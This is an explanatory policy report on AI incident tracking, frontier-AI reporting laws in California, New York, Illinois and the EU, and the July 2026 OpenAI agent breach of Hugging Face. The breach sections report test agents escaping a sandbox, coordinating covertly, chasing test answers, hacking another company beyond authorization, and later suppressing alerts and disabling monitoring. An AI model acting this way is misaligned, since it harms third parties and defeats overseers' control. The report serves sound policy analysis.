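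Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and either merges the event with an existing entry or creates a new one. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories.

The OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from September 14, 2026. Another OECD page, with an entry from September 16, showed about 17,048. The OECD is reclassifying entries from before November 2024 with its current method, which may explain the lower total.

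#### What the counts include and miss

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards. The OECD's software classifies some warnings as hazards even when no particular system has malfunctioned. In September it logged both the UN human rights chief's call for regulation and Amodei's prediction that AI agents could take over the internet. It also made two entries, both dated September 12, for the news that AI executives wanted to slow development. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, so a story that stays in the news can count several times.

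Both databases miss incidents that never reach the press. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts for this reason. The gap matters most for frontier AI, because a developer may be the only one to know that a model evaded monitoring during internal use. A business may also prefer not to disclose that an AI agent destroyed the business's files.

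Incident counts are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. TIME reporter Booth (2026) used the AI Incident Database to show that reported incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. The OECD, however, says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, because the news now covers AI much more. Neither figure is adjusted for growth in AI use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* makes better use of such data by tracking how media attention shifts among 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks.

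Classifying incidents in detail takes more work than collecting them. In 2024, only 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database had labels from one detailed system for describing harms, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that MIT now uses language models to classify the database's incidents because people cannot keep up.

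Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, wants governments to collect safety statistics too. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without them, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes.

### California's definition

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

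- Tampering with or theft of a model: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems. Someone must be hurt.
- Catastrophe: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act defines this risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Property damage can be enough without an injury.
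- Loss of control: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Someone must be hurt.
- Deception: a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the company's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". No one has to be hurt.

Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that developers must report before serious harm occurs. They would not have to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, until someone had been hurt as a result. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The narrower definition spares Cal OES from sorting through minor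 events, but it also excludes many near misses that could warn of more serious incidents.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so a model that escapes control and endangers people does not trigger it under the loss-of-control category until the model has injured someone.

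The act requires developers to report incidents only with models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, however capable a smaller model may be. It encourages them to report incidents with other models. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

#### What Cal OES must do with a report

Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers, but the act sets no deadline for the review and does not say what it must involve. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office only "may review" those reports.

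After the review, Cal OES has no stated duty to answer the developer or do anything about the danger. It or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and legislature an annual report that combines anonymized information from the incidents it has reviewed.

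The legislature's findings state that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but the act requires Cal OES only to receive, review and summarize the reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on January 1, 2027. Both set shorter reporting deadlines than California's but do not substantially widen the range of incidents. The Illinois act uses the same four incident categories as California's law, almost word for word. Its definitions closely track those of both California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

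Developers operating in both New York and California will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. New York's period starts when a developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interpreted as covering only incidents that had definitely happened. A developer with strong but incomplete evidence would therefore have less room to wait in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed matching California's deadline, but legislators negotiated the shorter one.

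New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, whereas Cal OES is a disaster agency. The New York office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It must review developers' reports and consider sending them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general both receive the reports and must review them.

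Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. The New York figures come from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face these penalties. Neither act penalizes an agency for ignoring a report.

New York, from 2028, and Illinois, from 2029, also require annual reports that include any changes the agency recommends to the act. Officials can therefore propose a remedy each year, although legislators need not adopt it. New York's stated expectations are more modest than California's. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's text, reporting lets the government "monitor effectively", but they don't include California's words about assessing and responding.

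### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has separate rules for incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models and those involving high-risk systems. Both define a serious incident more broadly than the American laws do. The definition covers any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

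Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duty began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

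The code of practice gives developers who sign its safety chapter two days to file an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, and the code does not require an injury, so it covers part of the gap that California left.

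Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred. The general deadline is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for widespread or infrastructure-related harm. The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report, and inform the Commission.

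This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring the recipient to act, although the authority decides which measures are appropriate. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has little practical effect because it covers few, if any, systems.

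### The federal government and the channel with China

No US federal law imposes a general duty on frontier developers to report AI safety incidents. Some older product rules can apply. For instance, manufacturers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. But such rules depend on the product, so they do not cover every business that uses a general-purpose model.

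The federal government has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI because it worries about overregulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. All three state laws would let developers meet state reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. New York would still require copies of the reports.

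After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If AI agents from one country attacked networks in the other, the channel could help officials establish quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But creating the channel does not by itself oblige either government to use it or to act on the information it receives.

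American officials also can't share information about AI incidents they don't know about. A developer may have to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) but not to the federal government, and Cal OES may forward the report but does not have to. Unless the developer or a state volunteers the information, the federal government could learn about an American model's failure from the press or from China.

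### The reporting laws compared

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Cal OES reviews the report and publishes combined information for the governor and legislature each year | Forward the report |
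| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risks | New office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | The office reviews the report, considers sending it to the attorney general, and reports annually | Forward the report and write rules |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four categories as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risks | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Both offices review the report, and the agency reports annually | Forward the report |
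| EU, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing specific to an individual report | The Commission may demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or impose fines |
| EU, Article 73 (largely postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread or infrastructure-related harm | National market surveillance authority | Take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the Commission | Choose the measures |
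| US federal law | No general duty for frontier developers | None | None | None | Nothing | Existing agencies may use their general powers |

### A hospital that loses its records

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its computer system to free up storage space. The agent runs on a frontier model that the EU also classifies as having systemic risk. It misinterprets the task and deletes thousands of patients' records. The hospital cancels appointments for a week, but nobody is injured.

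In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report. The categories for theft and loss of control both require an injury. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the lost records might count toward the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe, but one hospital's loss is unlikely to exceed it. The deception category covers deception of the developer, so it would not apply even if the agent had lied to hospital staff about what it had deleted. The result would be the same in Illinois and probably in New York, where the shorter deadline would make no difference.

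A European hospital's loss would be much more likely to qualify. The deletion could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Under the code, the developer would have 15 days to send an initial report to the AI Office. If the hospital counted as critical infrastructure and had no backup, the disruption might be irreversible and the deadline would be two days. The AI Office could then investigate the model but would not have to. Article 73 probably wouldn't apply even after the postponed dates, because an agent that manages storage is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

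The result in California could be different if a patient had an allergic reaction because a doctor could no longer see the record of the allergy, since the incident would then involve bodily injury. The developer would have to decide whether the agent's mistake was a "loss of control", a term that SB 53 does not define. The developer could argue that the agent had simply done a bad job with the access it had, and the hospital could answer that nobody had authorized the deletion. Whether the same failure was reportable could therefore depend on whether a patient was injured and how a lawyer interpreted the term.

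Both public databases could record the original deletion if a journalist covered it, whether or not any law required a report, but it would appear in neither if the hospital did not disclose it. The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, which led to proposals to amend SB 53, raised a similar question about harm to computer systems without physical injury.

### Whether to collect reports before writing response rules

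The case for starting with reports is that legislators don't yet know enough to decide what should follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that acting early could entrench ineffective policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while companies, which have much of the expertise, manage the risks, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

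In a new field, it is reasonable to collect reports before deciding what responses to require. A law written before the first reports arrive might require the same response to a stolen model and a deceptive one, although they need different remedies. Developers may also be more candid if their reports are confidential and can't lead to orders against them.

Incident reports protect no one if they go unread. The three states have partly addressed this problem by requiring officials to review developers' incident reports. The problem is greater for reports from the public, which officials may leave unread, and for the summaries of internal risk that developers must also send to Cal OES. A review without a deadline also offers limited protection. If a model learns to evade its developer's monitoring and an official reads the report six months later, the model may already be obsolete.

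The plan to learn from reports also depends on getting enough of them. Under the current definitions, Cal OES could receive very few, and readers might then learn little from its first annual report about whether AI had been safe that year. An empty report could mean that nothing went wrong, that developers failed to notice incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the four categories. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents, and that the state still has to decide how to prioritize that information. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES.

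States could require prompt triage without deciding in advance how to respond to every danger. They could require an agency to read each report within a few days, decide which other authorities need it and record its reasons. The EU already requires something similar when its scientific panel sends a qualified alert. Including near misses would provide more evidence but also increase the number of reports. States would then need to hire people who can tell a harmless software error from an early sign of losing control. Without them, Cal OES could receive more reports and still not know which are urgent.

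## The July 2026 OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The breach was also an early test of SB 53, which had taken effect that January, but neither that law nor the EU AI Act clearly required OpenAI to report it. The officials who pursued the company relied mainly on general consumer protection law.

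### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately in an environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents escaped that environment on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its normal safeguards on, played a smaller part.

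The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the right answer but continued because public material about the test suggested that the grading would also cover their method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the break-in did not raise their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

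OpenAI reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained login credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. METR independently reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

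California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a shorter duration of about two and a half days. The two figures probably have different starting points. Agents began trying to fetch material from Hugging Face on July 8, three days before they broke into its production systems.

Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had "no impact" on customer data, referring to its own customers. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account on another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, according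 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The known harm was limited to exposed data and compromised systems.

### Who saw the early signs

OpenAI staff had seen agents evading restrictions more than six weeks before the break-in.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents went online when they were not allowed to | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
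| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call security staff, who traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test | The staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that the agents' activity had caused | Incident responders, who found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about, and tests resumed on July 7 |
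| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Security staff | OpenAI stopped the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Someone was assigned to read the last three signs. On June 27 the on-call staff investigated the alert and discovered that agents were using the service as a message board. The decision they then made looks wrong in hindsight, but a test of hacking ability is bound to produce suspicious network activity, which makes a real escape harder to pick out. The more avoidable failure was that eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about the message board their own on-call staff had found.

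It is less clear who was supposed to act when the team noticed troubling behavior by the models in late May. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing how it responds to "alignment incidents" in training and testing, and it plans to centralize its incident response. The company seems to have clearly assigned responsibility for security alerts, but not for evidence that agents were cooperating in ways no one had approved.

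OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape and broke its internal policies.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. The two sides in the lawsuit give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on July 19 led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and a conversation with Hugging Face then confirmed the agents' involvement. On either account, OpenAI took more than a week to realize what its agents had done.

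### What the reporting laws required

#### California

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Without an injury or a catastrophe, only the law's deception category could have applied, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, ExploitGym. A lawyer could dispute that because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not secret cooperation between agents. Even then, the state would have needed evidence that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

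If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it to Cal OES, and the office would have had to review the report. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on July 21, the day after it made the connection. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A reporting duty would therefore have given the state more detail about this breach but probably not an earlier warning. The duty could have mattered more for escapes that OpenAI did not disclose.

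State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the breach that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September, Pho reported, Wiener was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. Newsom had argued in his veto message that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

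#### The European Union

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible.

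There are good arguments both for and against a duty to report the breach under the Act. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of the testing exemption. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to a second gap, since the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model reaches the market. The research model never reached the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already available to customers. A regulator could also argue that agents running commands on another company's servers have left the test environment. OpenAI could reply that it never intended a real-world test and that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol involved was not the one it sold.

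The timing also limited the Commission, whose enforcement powers took effect about three weeks after the break-in. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. By autumn, the Commission was sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents.

OpenAI did file an EU incident report about a separate escape, in which its agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered that escape. The Next Web inferred from a Commission official's comments that the Commission was examining the report's substance, not just recording its arrival. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on a model that was on the market. The filing shows that OpenAI was willing to use the EU reporting channel, but it does not settle whether the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach.

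### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The draft was dated July 13, before the breach became public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The sponsors then cited the breach as an example of the danger they had in mind.

The bill would require the largest developers to report certain serious incidents to the federal government and to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Rep. Ted Lieu's office argued that no existing rule requires developers to keep a working way to intervene when an AI system behaves dangerously. The bill would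 fill the gap between receiving a warning and acting on it, although the department could still decide whether to issue an order.

On August 6, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By late September that timetable looked unrealistic, since a House committee chairman expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027. IAPP reported that Lieu and other House Democrats were also preparing for a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won control of the House. Some Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist losing some of their jurisdiction.

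### OpenAI's own response

OpenAI could act immediately because it controlled the models. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the July 19 alert and blocked the test entirely on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but it found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. It stopped training and using the main model on July 25.

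OpenAI (2026) reports that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw a review with outside advisers. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behavior and published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The response was prompt and fairly open, but OpenAI decided which models to stop and when it was safe to restart them.

On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety testing, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in his lawsuit, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

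### State attorneys general

The first state officials to pursue OpenAI were from outside California. A multistate letter to the company, dated August 4 and on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead, described how an agent had escaped and attacked Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). On August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

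Other states asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI describes it as an internal model that only a few staff used. This difference could matter in court because consumer protection law usually concerns what a company sells or tells the public.

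Bonta opened his investigation in September. He had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter summarizing Politico's reporting. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, ten weeks after the company's disclosure.

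#### California's lawsuit

On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court under two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

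Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

Xinhua reported that, according to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The count does not establish how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because a brief, harmless exit from a test environment and a multiday attack on another company could each count as one loss of control. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details about all the incidents and answered his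 subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which supports Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Those disclosures have no bearing on whether OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, as the suit alleges.

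Bonta is asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum. The allegations remain unproven, and the court has not yet decided whether unsafe AI testing counts as a public nuisance.

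On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over its safety measures, citing an Axios report that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and also accused it of an unfair business practice, Walker reported.

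### The Federal Trade Commission

On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its consumer protection powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify, Axios reported. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, quoted OpenAI as promising to "engage constructively" with the agency.

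According to Walker, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach in July. The breach may have changed what the agency asked about, but it cannot have prompted the investigation. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was skeptical of the companies' warnings and accused them of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. A regulator can therefore investigate safety incidents without accepting the claim that advanced AI threatens humanity.

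Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that President Trump set up. In early October, after an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, the force announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of any incident and fix the problem. The announcement is not a statute, and it is uncertain what penalty, if any, a company would face for ignoring it. Still, it went further than the administration's earlier position, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summed up by telling the labs to take responsibility for themselves.

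### Did the breach have an owner?

One reading of these events is that general law did make someone responsible for responding. Laws against unfair practices and public nuisances cover conduct that legislators did not foresee, such as a swarm of test agents attacking another company, and they do not require a death or a billion dollars in damage. They also let Bonta demand documents and ask a judge to order changes, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53. Through his investigation, he obtained an admission that OpenAI had not made publicly, about the number of incidents. If he wins, OpenAI will have to comply with the court's order.

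Bonta, Marshall and the FTC could all lawfully have done nothing. None of them had a deadline for assessing the breach or had to explain a decision to leave it alone. California sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. By then OpenAI had shut down the model that caused most of the damage, introduced GPT-6 Astra and canceled the release of a successor.

The second reading is right about responsibility for the response, because no rule clearly required any public body to act on this breach. Enforcers who choose their cases can prioritize a fraud case or an election campaign over an AI breach, and the public cannot hold them to a timetable. They can also address the danger only through the laws they enforce, so a court can decide whether OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether anyone can safely test a model with these abilities.

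But the first reading accounts for Bonta's power to investigate and sue, which a duty to act would not have provided on its own. He had no duty to use that power, but for the people whose systems were at risk, an official who chose to use it was probably more useful than a mandatory review by Cal OES would have been.

The breach shows that a frontier developer can lose control of its agents, and that those agents can attack another company, without clearly triggering either of the main reporting laws. It also shows that officials can apply general law to such an event afterward, but not how often they will. This case was unusually likely to attract their attention. The victim was an AI company with the skill to detect the attack and a platform from which to announce it. OpenAI then confirmed its role, and the story became international news. The incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed are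 a better guide to what happens without that publicity. By Bonta's figures, there were more than 50, and the public learned this only because he chose to investigate a different incident.

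## Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19

Economists, investigators and public health experts warned of serious danger before both the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Banking and public health already had agencies with staff, budgets and legal powers, which frontier AI mostly lacks. The two cases show what can happen to a warning when a suitable institution exists but no rule requires it to respond.

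### Warnings about the financial system

#### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

Each August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City invites central bankers and economists to a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The 2005 conference was about the career of Alan Greenspan, who had led the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, for 18 years. One speaker was Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies.

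In *The Greenspan Era* (2005), Rajan traced the danger to how the financial industry paid people. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s were cautious because they earned largely fixed salaries and knew that depositors might flee if they blundered. The investment managers who had since taken over much of their role gained more from high returns than they lost from low ones. That gave them a reason to take "tail" risks, which usually bring in steady income but very occasionally cause an enormous loss. For example, a manager who guarantees other people's debts collects premiums and seems to beat the competition until a debtor defaults. Investors also compared managers with one another, which made it safer for managers to make the same bets as everyone else. Low interest rates encouraged managers both to take tail risks and to copy one another.

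In earlier crises, banks had helped by lending when other investors would not. Rajan doubted that they still could. Banks were selling many of their ordinary loans but keeping the part that would take the first losses, and they relied more than before on being able to trade in the markets. If the markets froze, banks might need cash at the same time as everyone else.

He concluded that these changes might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a "catastrophic meltdown", and said no one would know whether the worry was serious until the system had been tested. His suggestions included supervising hedge funds and requiring top managers to keep part of their pay, perhaps 10 percent, in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

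Rajan had a nearly ideal audience for his warning, and he got an answer the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Kohn, a Fed governor, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which put great trust in private interest and technological change. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. The exchange was substantive, and the published version of Rajan's paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), thanks Kohn by name. But nobody was required to find out after the conference who was right. Rajan was also speaking only for himself, and his paper states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the IMF.

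#### William White and the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, provides banking services to central banks and helps them cooperate. William White, a Canadian economist, joined it in 1994 and later led its Monetary and Economic Department. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2025), White recalled that the BIS had been writing about excessive debt since the early 1990s, in public reports and in papers for the central bankers who met there, including those from the US Federal Reserve.

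White thought central banks should "lean" against a credit boom with tighter regulation and higher interest rates, so that the eventual bust would do less damage. Many Fed officials had respectable reasons for preferring to "clean" up after a bust. It is hard to tell a bubble from a justified rise in prices, and raising interest rates enough to stop one can put people out of work even if no crisis was coming. White says people at the Fed "systematically resisted" his view.

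Central bankers heard White repeatedly and in person, but they disagreed with him, and the BIS had no authority to overrule them. The title of a *Der Spiegel* article about him, "The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear" (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009), is a little unfair to them.

The BIS also qualified its public warnings. Its *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007) came out on June 24, 2007, less than two months before credit markets seized up. The conclusion listed four sets of concerns, including that a shock could have unexpected consequences because most assets were already "priced to perfection", and called for tighter conditions. But the report also described banks as generally stronger than at a similar point in earlier cycles, and financial firms as well placed to withstand the likely near-term strains. It added that rising debt and more aggressive risk-taking could bring "more severe tests in the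 medium term".

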